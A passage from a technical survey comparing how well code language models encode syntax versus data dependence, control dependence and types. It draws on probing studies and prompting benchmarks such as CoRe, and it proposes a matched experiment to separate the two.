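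Training on type labels, by contrast, has made deliberate use of names. In *Learning Type Inference for Enhanced Dataflow Analysis*, Seidel, Baker Effendi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 220-million-parameter CodeT5+ to predict type annotations and reached 71.27% accuracy on a TypeScript benchmark. They wanted the model to use clues from how developers name variables and methods. That is sensible for a practical tool, but the score therefore doesn't measure type inference from program logic.

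### Asking for every dependent pair

In 2024, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, asked four models to list all pairs of statements with a control or data dependence. Each model analysed its own solutions to 164 programming problems, so the code wasn't in an unfamiliar style. The table gives the F1 scores, from 0 to 1, with Joern as the reference:

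| Model | Control, Java | Control, Python | Data, Java | Data, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| MagicCoder 6.7B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

DeepSeek-Coder had the highest precision on data dependence, but only 12% of the pairs it listed in Java and 15% in Python were correct. It found 4% to 5% of the real pairs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that control dependence is easier because keywords such as `if` mark it in the text.

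Some of the failures may be due more to the question than to the code. MagicCoder correctly named four control dependences in a Java method that splits a list in two, sorts one part and merges the two parts, but it answered that the method had no data dependences. A model that had written this method would very likely connect the merged list with the statement that returns it, so MagicCoder may not have learned what "data dependence" means.

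*Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) also found that prompted models were poor at producing data-flow graphs and that prompts encouraging reasoning didn't help.

### CoRe: definitions, examples and stronger models

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *CoRe*. Their prompts define each kind of dependence and include five to seven worked examples. The benchmark has 12,553 questions about 180 functions, each 21 to 100 lines long, in C/C++, Java and Python. People checked the labels, so the benchmark doesn't rely on a single analyser.

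Some questions ask whether one variable or line depends on another, possibly through intermediate steps, and if so, for a chain of direct dependences connecting them. Others ask for everything that a given variable or line depends on, and only a complete and correct list counts. Xie and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on a subset of the questions. These are the scores of six of them, in percent:

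| Model | Yes/no F1, data | Yes/no F1, control | Correct chain, data | Correct chain, control | Full list, data | Full list, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 77.5 | 41.9 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 92.3 | 49.4 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 38.9 | 48.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 76.9 | 88.8 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 20.6 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 77.1 | 61.9 | 43.2 | 12.3 | 29.1 |
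| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.2 | 70.3 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The first four are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They did better than the others on most tasks.

Nearly all the models have a higher yes/no score on control dependence than on data dependence, but the baselines differ. The right answer is "yes" for 239 of the 489 control questions and 209 of the 590 data questions, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 66 on control and 52 on data. Llama 3.1 is only about 5 points above the baseline on control and about 11 above it on data.

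List length also partly explains the large gap on full lists. A variable has 7.7 data sources on average, while a line has 4.0 control sources, so a model has more chances to make a mistake on a data list. If a model got each source right independently with probability q, it would complete a list of k sources with probability qᵏ. Gemini's scores then correspond to a q of about 0.93 for control and 0.91 for data. This estimate ignores wrongly added items and the variation in list length, but it suggests that Gemini found individual data dependences almost as reliably as control dependences.

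The share of correct chains was 24% to 45% lower in functions with many conditions than in those with few. Early exits such as `return` and `break` lowered the share of complete lists by up to 21.7%, which fits the earlier point that control dependence does not follow nesting when code exits early.

The largest drop, up to 49.5% in yes/no F1, came when the source was further down in the code than the variable it affects, which happens in loops. In an example on Xie and colleagues' poster, line 15 sets a variable `nc`, and line 10 subtracts `nc` from another variable in the next iteration. Claude 3.7's score fell more than any other model's on such questions.

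The prompt also affected the answers. When Xie and colleagues asked only for yes or no, without a chain, precision rose and recall fell. Asking for a chain thus made the models more likely to answer "yes". The models also did up to 5.7% better when given only the relevant function instead of the whole file.

### Dependences in a particular run

The newest prompting results concern what happens when a program runs. In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) took 480 questions from tests in 12 large Python projects and recorded the correct answers by running the tests. The best of five models, which included GPT-5.4, answered 37.71% correctly. The models did comparatively well on control flow within a function and on exceptions. Data flow was hardest, and the best model scored 6% on it.

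A typical data-flow question gives a function and ten of its variables and asks which def-use pairs occur during a given test. To answer, a model must work out which branches the program takes. In the six-line function, for instance, n = 20 produces only one of the two edges into line 6 that a static analysis keeps. The 6% is not comparable with CoRe's scores, because it reflects the difficulty of simulating a run inside a large project as well as that of tracing values. Taherkhani and colleagues found that 93% of the best model's wrong answers were real errors about the program's behaviour rather than formatting problems or small numerical slips.

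All the models in these benchmarks are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so none of the scores shows what current systems can't do.

### Asking for types with and without names

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, asked 64 models for the types of 188 functions from Haskell's standard library. Each prompt gives a function's code and the types of all the functions it calls, so the answer follows by logic. A second version of the benchmark replaces every meaningful name with a letter and a number. A small function in that style might look like this:

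```haskell
f1 :: T1 -> T1
f2 :: [t1] -> T1
f3 f4 = f1 (f2 f4)
```

`f2` takes a list with elements of any type `t1` and returns a `T1`. `f1` takes that `T1` and returns a `T1`, so the type of `f3` is `[t1] -> T1`. If the functions were named `not` and `null` instead of `f1` and `f2`, and the type were `Bool` instead of `T1`, a model might produce the answer from memory.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the version without names, getting 105 of the 188 functions right (55.85%). This version tests much the same ability as TypeProbe's result-type task, where probing SantaCoder and CodeLlama showed little sign of it in unannotated Python. He et al. report that fine-tuning on code tended to make models overfit to names, while models fine-tuned on mathematics were more likely to solve the task by reasoning.

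*TypyBench* (2025) had models infer types for whole Python projects without type annotations. The predicted types were often similar to the original ones, but the models had trouble with nested types, such as a dictionary of lists, and many predictions contradicted others in the same project.

### Why prompts and probes can disagree

Probing and prompting gave very different results for CodeLlama. Ma and colleagues' probe predicted data dependences from the model's hidden states well above chance, but when Nguyen and colleagues prompted a version of CodeLlama to list data dependences, its F1 was at most 0.02.

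One reason is that the probe learns the task, including Joern's conventions about what counts as a dependence, from thousands of labelled pairs. A prompted model has only the wording of the question and perhaps a few examples. It also has to find the pairs itself and write them in the right format, while the probe classifies one given pair at a time.

The information may also be present in a form that the model doesn't use when it answers. This would explain why Chen and colleagues, and Lucchetti and Guha, could correct some wrong answers by changing only the hidden states. For CodeLlama, though, the probe may have computed much of this information itself.

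A prompted model can find a dependence that a probe misses, because it can do more computation after it has read the program. A reasoning model can write down that line 14 uses the value from line 12, then use that written step to work out the next one. A probe on the program's own tokens has access only to what the model computed while reading them.

The question also specifies which dependence to find. In a decoder, the hidden states on line 10 of the loop in Xie and colleagues' example can't reflect the assignment on line 15, but the hidden states of a question placed after the code can reflect both lines. This may also be why Wu and colleagues' small model answered nearly every question about a single variable correctly, although a probe couldn't read most of the variables' values at the end of each line.

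## Whether dependences and types are recovered worse than syntax

Code models' raw probing scores are mostly higher on syntax tasks than on semantic ones, which fits the common claim that their hidden states encode syntax well and semantics less well. Ma and colleagues call performance on their semantic tasks "relatively low" compared with syntax, and Gorgone and Carcassi cite Troshin and Chirkova for a similar view. But the syntax tasks are often easier for reasons unrelated to syntax, and some results on types and data flow show the opposite pattern.

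Troshin and Chirkova's claim that models may miss complex properties also covers more than dependences and types. Their example is semantic equivalence, which they tested by having a probe separate accepted from rejected solutions to one programming exercise. The models did little better than a classifier that only counted tokens. Judging whether a whole program is correct is much harder than finding one data-flow edge, so this result is weak evidence about dependences.

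### Syntax scores in the two classifier studies

In Troshin and Chirkova's main syntax task, a linear probe uses a token's hidden state to predict the token's path from the root of the syntax tree. For example, [1, 2, 1] means the root's first child, then that node's second child, then that node's first child. The probe chooses among the 15 most frequent paths. Its error was 0.011 for PLBART's encoder and 0.013 for CodeT5's. In the same table, the errors for data-flow edges were 0.167 and 0.161, more than ten times as high.

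Using only the most frequent paths probably makes this task much easier. The six-line function begins with `int f(int n) {`, and the seven tokens on that line have the same paths in any Java method with one parameter and no modifiers such as `public`. The most frequent paths are likely to be of this kind. A probe could identify them from the token and its position in the text, without information about how the rest of the program is nested. The paths of tokens deep inside a loop are rarer, so the test probably omits most of them.

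The second syntax task is to predict the depth of the whole tree. The probe was off by about 0.87 levels on average for both encoders. This is far from the near-perfect result on token positions, though an average error in levels isn't comparable with an error rate.

Ma and colleagues also have two syntax tasks. In the first, they divide the syntax tree into subtrees, each a complete expression, and train a probe to decide whether two nodes belong to the same subtree. For example, `s` and `=` in `int s = 0;` belong to the same subtree, but `s` and the `=` of another declaration do not. The MCC on this task is above 0.70 in many layers and models, while CodeBERT's MCC for control and data dependence is above 0.60.

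The second task is to label each token with its syntactic role, with 36 possible labels for Java and 33 for C and C++. The role depends on context, so the parentheses in `if (n > 10)` belong to a parenthesised expression, while those in a method call belong to an argument list. The paper shows scores for this task only as curves.

The comparison between the pair tasks is the fairest in the two studies, because the tasks use the same programs, kind of probe and score. However, "above 0.70" and "above 0.60" are only lower limits. In the study's earliest version, CodeBERT's best MCC in Java was 0.687 for data dependence but 0.830 for control dependence. The two limits therefore don't show that models recover control dependence worse than syntax.

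### Rebuilding the whole syntax tree

Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, set a harder syntax task. They rebuilt complete syntax trees, including the labels of the inner nodes, from hidden states. Their probe works in three steps:

1. It maps each token's vector linearly into a smaller space, which had 128 dimensions in the main experiments.
2. It computes the squared distance between the mapped vectors of each pair of neighbouring tokens. Training makes this distance larger for neighbours whose branches meet higher in the tree.
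3. It splits the code at the largest distance, then splits each part at its own largest distance, until only single tokens remain. It picks each node's label by comparing the mapped vectors with a learned vector for every label.

In `s = n;`, the branches of `n` and the semicolon meet highest in the tree, those of `s` and `=` meet lower, and those of `=` and `n` meet lowest. The probe should therefore split off the semicolon first and then separate `s` from `= n`. The method adds a node for `= n`, which the original tree lacks, because every inner node must have two children. It removes this node at the end.

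The score is F1 over the inner nodes. A predicted node counts as correct only if its label, its first token and its last token all match the real tree. Each figure is for the model's best layer:

| Hidden states | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's input vectors | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa (trained on English) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
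| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

CodeBERT did about twice as well as the random network in Python and JavaScript, so its training made syntax easier to extract. The probe worked best with 64 to 128 dimensions, compared with 768 in the original vectors, which suggests that information about the tree takes up a small part of the hidden state.

About a quarter of the nodes that the probe predicted from CodeBERT for Python code were wrong, whereas the error on token positions was about 1%. The choice of syntax task can therefore change the result by more than the gap between syntax and data flow in Troshin and Chirkova's study.

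RoBERTa was trained on books and English Wikipedia, yet it achieves 82% to 86% of CodeBERT's improvement over the random network. Much of what the probe uses may come from general features of text, such as brackets, commas and which words tend to go together, so learning the syntax of code only partly explains these scores.

### Results that point the other way

In the cluster analysis by Anand and colleagues, data flow scored higher than distance in the syntax tree. But tree distance may be a poor measure of syntax. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a function's parameter `b` is four steps from both the parameter `c` and the keyword `return`, although the two parameters are more closely related syntactically. A model could represent the grammar well without representing the number of steps.

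Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of the common claim: semantic properties tend to be better encoded than structural ones. They trained linear probes for 15 tasks, each with 10,000 Java methods, on eight code models and on the English model BERT. These are the results for six of the tasks, in percent:

| Task | Chance | BERT | Best code model | Gain over BERT |
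|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a misspelled type | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 | 6.0 |
| Classify a keyword, operator or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 25.2 |
| Detect two swapped tokens | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 19.8 |
| Detect a wrong identifier | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 | 16.4 |
| Count the distinct variables | 10 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 11.2 |
| Count independent paths through the method | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 4.9 |

The disagreement is partly about terminology. The "semantic" tasks here mostly involve detecting corrupted code, and the "structural" ones involve counting or measuring complexity. None of the 15 tasks tests for an individual dependence. The counting tasks also require the probe to predict an exact number from a single vector for the whole method, which would be difficult even if the model represented each part well.

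Karmakar and Robbes draw a more cautious overall conclusion than Troshin and Chirkova. They report that most of the code models beat BERT on only 7 of the 15 tasks. In their table of scores, most of the code models beat BERT on nine, although on one of these, three of the models lead by just 0.3 percentage points. BERT came third on some of the complexity tasks, mainly because most of the code models did badly on them.

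Types don't fit the common claim well either. In Gorgone and Carcassi's experiments, a linear probe identified an argument's type almost perfectly, close to the score on the token-position task. Both tasks require only one vector, and in both the text near the token gives strong clues to the answer. Scores were much lower for result types in unannotated Python, which lack such clues.

### Why the raw gap is hard to interpret

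One difference between the tasks is how many vectors the probe has to relate. The errors for CodeT5's encoder in Troshin and Chirkova's table were:

| Task | Vectors given to the probe | Labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the syntax tree | 1 | 15 | 0.013 |
| Is the variable declared? | 1 | 2 | 0.014 |
| Is the variable misused? | 1 | 2 | 0.046 |
| Data-flow edge | 2 | 3 | 0.161 |
| Name of a masked variable | 1 (averaged over its occurrences) | 15 | 0.162 |

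Three of the four one-vector tasks have low errors, and two of these three concern variables rather than the tree. The data-flow task is also harder because a linear probe on two concatenated vectors can't compare them. The number of vectors explains the gap between tree positions and data flow at least as well as the distinction between syntax and semantics does. It doesn't explain every result, since predicting a masked name is as hard as predicting an edge.

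Another difference is that parts of the same expression are close together in the text, while a variable's value can come from many lines away. Suppose a function has 20 statements of five tokens each, and the syntax task is to predict whether two tokens belong to the same statement. All 200 pairs from the same statement are at most four tokens apart, but only 190 of the 4,750 pairs from different statements are that close. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, a rule based only on distance would have an expected accuracy of 98% and an MCC of about 0.96.

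The scores in Ma and colleagues' study appear to be well below that. Either their pairs were harder than random ones, or their probe made poor use of position. Still, the rule shows how easy a syntactic relation can be to recover when the alternatives are far apart. The tree-building probe of Hernández López and colleagues also benefits from short distances, because it only compares neighbouring tokens.

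Also, a node in the syntax tree may be a single token, while a node in a dependence graph is usually a whole statement, which makes a shared variable harder to detect.

Finally, the probes differ between studies. The tree-building probe is linear apart from the distances it computes, so it can do little parsing by itself. Ma and colleagues use a multi-layer network, which can learn much more of the task from its training labels. A stronger probe usually raises the scores of both the trained model and the random one, and can narrow the gap between them.

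### Subtracting the baselines

A partial remedy is to compare each score with what a simpler method achieves on the same task. The gain alone can mislead, because a baseline of 0.90 leaves room for a gain of only 0.10. A useful second measure is the share of the available room that the model fills:

share = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The table uses accuracy except where it gives another score:

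| Property | Model | Score | Baseline | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree, Python (F1) | CodeBERT | 0.751 | random layers, 0.371 | 0.380 | 60% |
| Syntax tree, Python (F1) | CodeBERT | 0.751 | RoBERTa, 0.684 | 0.067 | 21% |
| Control dependence, Java (MCC) | CodeBERT | 0.830 | random weights, 0.748 | 0.082 | 33% |
| Data dependence, Java (MCC) | CodeBERT | 0.687 | random weights, 0.644 | 0.043 | 12% |
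| Data-flow edge | CodeT5 | 0.839 | always "no edge", about 0.5 | 0.339 | 68% |
| Is the variable declared? | CodeT5 | 0.986 | always "declared", 0.90 | 0.086 | 86% |
| Is the variable misused? | CodeT5 | 0.954 | always "correct", 0.5 | 0.454 | 91% |
| Argument type, unannotated Python | CodeLlama | 0.965 | chance, 0.125 | 0.840 | 96% |
| Result type, unannotated Python | CodeLlama | 0.565 | chance, 0.125 | 0.440 | 50% |

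The 0.90 for declared variables comes from Karmakar and Robbes, who used it to criticise that task's imbalance. The baseline for misused variables is 0.5 because Troshin and Chirkova paired each misused variable with a correct one, according to the version of their paper that describes this task. CodeT5, with an error of 0.046, therefore does much better than guessing.

For CodeBERT, subtracting the random network's score makes the common claim that dependences are recovered worse than syntax look stronger. Control dependence has a higher raw score than the syntax tree, but its gain over the random network is only about a fifth as large. Data dependence has a raw score only 0.064 lower than the tree's, but the tree's gain is nearly nine times as large.

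That comparison is flawed because F1 and MCC are different scales, the programs are in different languages, and the simpler tree-building probe leaves more room for the model's training to make a difference. The choice of baseline matters just as much. When RoBERTa replaces the random network, the gain for syntax drops from 0.380 to 0.067. No exact scores are available for an English model on data and control dependence, so it is unknown how much of their smaller gains would remain.

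Stronger baselines also change the other results. On data-flow edges, CodeT5 closes 68% of the gap between a constant answer and a perfect score, but a rule that only compares names would be a much stronger baseline. Troshin and Chirkova also use a stronger baseline, which predicts the most common label for each pair of tokens. The models beat it in the version of the study with these errors, but the margin appears only in a plot. On tree positions, the probe would still remove about 98% of a constant answer's errors even if one path accounted for 30% of the examples. A classifier given each token and its place in the text might also remove most of those errors, but the study doesn't include one.

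Guessing between the return types of the two available functions would give the correct result type 50% to 56% of the time. Measured against that baseline, CodeLlama's share falls from 50% to between 1% and 13%. The baseline for argument types is also strong, because the form of the literal usually indicates its type.

Data dependence seems harder to extract from CodeBERT than the syntax tree, since probe scores for it are only slightly higher than with random weights. The evidence that control dependence is harder to extract than syntax is weaker. Type scores seem to depend mainly on whether the nearby text reveals the type.

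### A matched experiment

A fair test would ask a syntactic question and a semantic question about the same pairs of tokens. Each pair could be two occurrences of one variable, where the first sets it and the second reads it. The semantic question would be whether a def-use edge joins them, and the syntactic question would be whether their statements are siblings in the syntax tree.

The six-line function provides all four combinations of answers with a single edit. In the edited version, `s = -1;` replaces the unrelated declaration on line 5:

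| Pair | Line 5 | Def-use edge? | Siblings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s on line 2, s on line 6 | `String t = "ok";` | yes | yes |
| s on line 4, s on line 6 | `String t = "ok";` | yes | no |
| s on line 2, s on line 6 | `s = -1;` | no | yes |
| s on line 4, s on line 6 | `s = -1;` | no | no |

The new line overwrites s before the function returns it, so both def-use edges disappear. The sibling labels stay the same. Both versions of line 5 contain five code tokens, so the distances stay the same too, as long as the model's tokenizer doesn't split them differently.

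With many such functions, a researcher could balance the four combinations at every distance. Distance then wouldn't help a probe answer either question, and knowing one answer wouldn't help with the other. Matching names wouldn't help either, because every pair has the same name. Some of the reads would have to be inside conditionals or loops. Otherwise, a probe could answer the sibling question by checking only whether the first statement is nested.

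The same probe would then have to be trained on both questions with the same number of examples. It should be a bilinear probe or a small multi-layer network, because both questions require comparing two vectors. Running it on the trained model, a copy with random weights and an English model would give gains in the same units. A larger gain for siblings than for def-use edges at most distances would be good evidence that the model makes this syntactic relation easier to extract than data dependence. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

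Control dependence needs a different set of pairs, each with a condition and a later statement. The programs would need early exits, because without them the nesting of the code determines both the control dependence and the syntactic relation. A type is a property of a single token, so the natural syntactic comparison is another such property, such as the token's syntactic role. A researcher could choose eight roles to match Gorgone and Carcassi's eight types and probe the same hidden state for both, using programs where neither a declaration nor a literal reveals the type.

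## Which models and which layers carry the most

GraphCodeBERT usually scores highest on data-flow edges between variables, while CodeT5 scores highest on control and data dependence between statements. The best encoders score similarly, and most of the large gaps are between encoders and decoders. Data flow, dependences and types are easiest to recover at different layers, partly because researchers probe for them at different places in the program.

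### GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder

Anand and colleagues mainly report results for each model's last layer, but an appendix covers earlier layers. These are their data-flow accuracies for four 12-layer encoders, averaged over the three labels. Guessing would give 0.33.

| Model | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
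| UniXcoder | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| CodeT5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Each figure comes from about 900 test pairs and has a standard error of about 0.01, so GraphCodeBERT's small lead over CodeBERT at layer 9 could be due to chance. At layer 5, CodeBERT is slightly ahead. These results show little benefit from GraphCodeBERT's extra training on data-flow edges.

CodeT5 is behind both models here, but its encoder scored highest on control and data dependence in the tests by Ma and colleagues, especially in its last few layers. GraphCodeBERT was slightly better on control flow and led on the inGraph task in Java. Different labels may explain some of the disagreement, because Ma and colleagues took theirs from Joern and applied them to whole statements. GraphCodeBERT's advantage is clearest on tests that use the labels it was trained on. Size probably doesn't explain CodeT5's lead, since its encoder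 has about half of the model's 220 million parameters, which makes it about as large as CodeBERT.

Karmakar and Robbes ranked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT joint first over their 15 tasks, with CodeT5 a distant third. The task closest to data dependence is counting a method's distinct variables, on which GraphCodeBERT scored 33.7%, CodeBERT 31.1%, UniXcoder 27.8% and CodeT5 24.1%. Karmakar and Robbes suspect that the training task matters most, because the three code models that did worse than BERT overall were trained only on tasks borrowed from English-language models. CodeBERT was also trained to tell real tokens from plausible fakes, which may teach it more about code than filling in masked tokens does. The models also differ in their data and number of layers, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of the training task.

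UniXcoder does much worse in its last layers. Its data-flow accuracy falls from 0.83 at layer 5 to 0.68 at layer 12, and Ma and colleagues also found it behind the other encoders after layer 7. Its accuracy in the test of whether two tokens are siblings in the syntax tree also falls, from 0.89 at layer 5 to 0.63 at layer 12, while CodeBERT still reaches 0.88 at layer 12. In Java, only 23 of UniXcoder's 144 attention heads give more weight to data-dependent tokens than to others, compared with 111 to 135 in the other three encoders.

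Ma and colleagues suggest that UniXcoder's hidden states are harder to read because of its mixture of training tasks or its use of the same weights as encoder and decoder. Another possible cause is its training to match a vector for the whole function with the function's comment, which could lead the last layers to summarise the function and drop details about single tokens. Karmakar and Robbes found that layer 8 was UniXcoder's best overall, so probing only the last layer would underestimate the model.

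### Encoders and decoders

Troshin and Chirkova probed both halves of two encoder-decoder models. These error rates are for each half's best layer, in the version of the study with the lower data-flow errors:

| Task | CodeT5 encoder | CodeT5 decoder | PLBART encoder | PLBART decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow edge | 0.161 | 0.230 | 0.167 | 0.191 |
| Is the variable declared? | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
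| Is the variable misused? | 0.046 | 0.176 | 0.080 | 0.112 |
| Position in the syntax tree | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

The encoder outperforms the decoder in every comparison, by a wide margin in CodeT5 and a narrower one in PLBART. Troshin and Chirkova attribute this to the encoder's purpose, which is to supply rich vectors to the decoder. The decoder uses its vector for one token to predict the next, so there is less need for that vector to retain everything about the current token.

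One-way attention probably explains some of the gap for misused variables, because the evidence that a name is wrong may come later in the function. It explains less of the gap for declared variables. CodeT5's decoder makes over four times as many errors on these as its encoder, even though the declaration and the end of its block both come before the use. The decoder can also use the encoder's vectors, which cover the whole input.

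Ma and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply between layers 24 and 25 of CodeT5+, where the encoder ends and the decoder begins. The drop was larger on inGraph than on single dependences, and they suggest that one-way attention makes long-range relations harder to represent. But the decoder starts from its own input vectors rather than from layer 24's output, and it receives information from the encoder through attention, so its first layer has had little chance to combine information. On syntactic roles, the score recovered quickly in the following layers.

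Decoder-only models are rare in the older comparisons. Karmakar and Robbes tried some and left them out because they scored poorly. They suggest that these models, which train on a continuous stream of files, may not represent a single function as a separate unit.

### Size

The cleanest tests of size compare two versions of the same model. In Troshin and Chirkova's experiments, the data-flow error was 0.162 for CodeT5-small and 0.161 for CodeT5-base, which has nearly four times as many parameters. For PLBART, it was 0.167 in both sizes. However, the larger versions did better on the tasks about single variables. In CodeT5, the error fell from 0.025 to 0.014 on declared variables and from 0.064 to 0.046 on misused variables. In PLBART, it fell from 0.042 to 0.019 on declared variables and from 0.080 to 0.053 on misused variables.

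The linear probe may miss a similar improvement on data flow because it can't compare the two ends of an edge, however good their vectors are. Repeating the size comparison with Troshin and Chirkova's larger probe would test this.

Anand and colleagues make a stronger claim, that models with billions of parameters encode significantly less about code than models with a few hundred million. Their last-layer data-flow results for the largest CodeT5+ are probably a copying error, but the appendix has separate figures for its middle layers:

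| Network probed | Size of the whole model | Data-flow accuracy, middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ encoder | 220 million | 0.83 |
| CodeT5+ encoder | 770 million | 0.84 |
| CodeT5+ encoder | 2 billion | 0.80 |
| CodeT5+ decoder | 2 billion | 0.72 |
| CodeGen (decoder only) | 3.7 billion | 0.75 |

The two lowest scores come from decoders, so the effects of size and architecture are hard to separate. The 2-billion-parameter model's encoder also follows a 350-million-parameter design and is about as large as the 770-million-parameter model's encoder, so the larger model's lower score is weak evidence about the effect of size. CodeGen reaches 0.80 in its last layer, slightly above CodeT5's 0.78. The claim has more support from the syntax tasks and from attention weights, where CodeGen's deeper layers recovered hardly any relations, but those comparisons also mix encoders with decoders.

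StarCoder and CodeLlama had no clear advantage over the small encoders in Ma and colleagues' study either. The researchers offer a different explanation, which is that large models may contain the same information in vectors so wide that it is hard to extract with a probe. StarCoder's vectors have 6,144 numbers, eight times as many as CodeBERT's. A bilinear probe for StarCoder would therefore need about 38 million weights, 64 times as many as for CodeBERT, all learned from the same number of examples.

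This is plausible, but Ma and colleagues don't test it, and a probe with more weights can also memorise more. One test would be to train the probes on progressively more programs. If width is the problem, the large models should catch up. Another would be to compress every model's vectors to the same length before probing, as the tree-building probe of Hernández López and colleagues does.

### Fine-tuning

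Fine-tuning a model usually makes these properties harder to recover with probes. Troshin and Chirkova fine-tuned PLBART on five tasks and probed each version. Probe performance fell most after fine-tuning on the two classification tasks, finding duplicate code and detecting defects. It barely fell after fine-tuning on Python-to-Java translation, perhaps because the input and output are both code. Generating code from a description and summarising code caused intermediate losses. Models trained on these tasks from scratch mostly scored much worse than the fine-tuned ones, so much of what the probes found after fine-tuning still came from pretraining.

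Anand and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning lowers probe accuracy most near the output. CodeRL is a fine-tuned version of a larger CodeT5. The two models have almost the same data-flow accuracy at layer 12 of 24 (0.787 and 0.790), but at the last layer CodeRL scores 0.780 and the original model scores 0.817. A CodeT5 fine-tuned to summarise code lost 0.03 at layer 5 and 0.05 at layer 12. CodeRL is much better than the original model at generating code, so a lower probe score doesn't mean that a model has become worse at programming.

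### The best layers for each relation

The table gives the layers with the best probe scores, with two exceptions. The tool-call row gives the layers where the signal is present, and the steering rows give the layers where Lucchetti and Guha added their vectors. The depths are approximate because some studies number layers from 0 and others from 1.

| Relation or property | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
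|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes in the same syntactic unit | four small encoders | 2–4 of 12 | 17–33% |
| Two nodes in the same syntactic unit | StarCoder, CodeLlama, CodeT5+ | 4–5 of 40, 32 and 24 | 10–21% |
| Syntactic role of a token | CodeT5 | about 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Data-flow edge between tokens | small models | usually 4–10 of 12 | 33–83% |
| Control and data dependence | CodeT5 | last few of 12 | near 100% |
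| Control and data dependence | StarCoder, CodeLlama | shallow layers | no exact figure |
| Dependence between tool calls | Qwen3-32B | 14–64 of 64 | 22–100% |
| Argument and result types | SantaCoder | 11–13 of 24 | 46–54% |
| Argument and result types | CodeLlama 7B | 14–18 of 32 | 44–56% |
| Steering type predictions | StarCoderBase 1B | 10–14 of 24 | 42–58% |
| Steering type predictions | StarCoderBase 7B | 19–23 of 42 | 45–55% |

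Sometimes a model's best layer scores only slightly higher than its other layers. For data dependence in Java, CodeBERT's best layer has an MCC only 0.043 higher than its input vectors, and its data-flow accuracy in the cluster analysis is the same at layers 5 and 9. When scores are this close, small differences between training runs can change which layer is best.

The early peak for pairs in the same syntactic unit is more consistent, appearing in all seven models that Ma and colleagues tested. These pairs are usually close together, so a model needs little processing to connect them. A token's syntactic role depends on more of its context and becomes easier to read in deeper layers.

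Troshin and Chirkova's finding that middle layers do best on data flow agrees with the cluster results, in which all four encoders do better at layer 9 than at layer 12. The exception is CodeT5, where Ma and colleagues found dependences easiest to read in the last few layers. The kind of edge may be part of the reason. Between layer 5 and the last layer, CodeT5's cluster accuracy rises from 0.81 to 0.90 on "computed from" edges but falls from 0.69 to 0.57 on pairs without an edge, so a different mix of pairs could change which layer does best.

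Probes score highest on the shallow layers of StarCoder and CodeLlama, and StarCoder's scores drop considerably in the deep layers. A decoder's last layers turn each token's vector into a prediction of the next token, which may overwrite information about the token itself. An encoder trained to fill in masked tokens predicts the token at the same position, so its late layers are more likely to keep that information.

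Sun and Kazakov's results for Qwen3-32B don't fit this pattern, because the signal for dependences between tool calls appears by layer 14 and lasts to the final layer. But a classifier can predict many of those dependences from the order of the calls alone, and a model may keep information about position into later layers than information about data flow.

### How the choice of token moves the peak

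Gorgone and Carcassi found that type information peaks near the middle layers of both models they tested. They read the hidden state at the gap where the function's name belongs, not at the argument. At the input, the gap's vector is the same in every program, so it contains nothing about the argument's type. Attention must first bring that information to the gap, which rules out a peak at layer 0.

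Ma and colleagues probe the vectors of each statement's own tokens. For `s = n;` in the six-line function, those vectors contain the names s and n before the model has done any processing, so a probe can use them immediately. The difference in CodeLlama between dependences, which appear in shallow layers, and types, which appear in middle layers, is therefore partly due to the researchers probing different tokens. Probing both properties at the same tokens would show how much of the difference remains.

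Type probes trained on unannotated Python lose accuracy after the middle layers, especially when variable names contradict the types. In these later layers, the model has to produce the missing part of the function's name. It may need the argument's type to choose between the functions, but it no longer needs the type after that.

Lucchetti and Guha's steering vectors also act near the middle layers, which agrees with the type probes. The evidence isn't fully independent, because SantaCoder and the smaller StarCoderBase are closely related models with the same number of layers. The vectors seem to steer the model back to the task of predicting a type more than toward any particular type, so the two experiments may involve different information at a similar depth.

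### Neurons and layers in newer models

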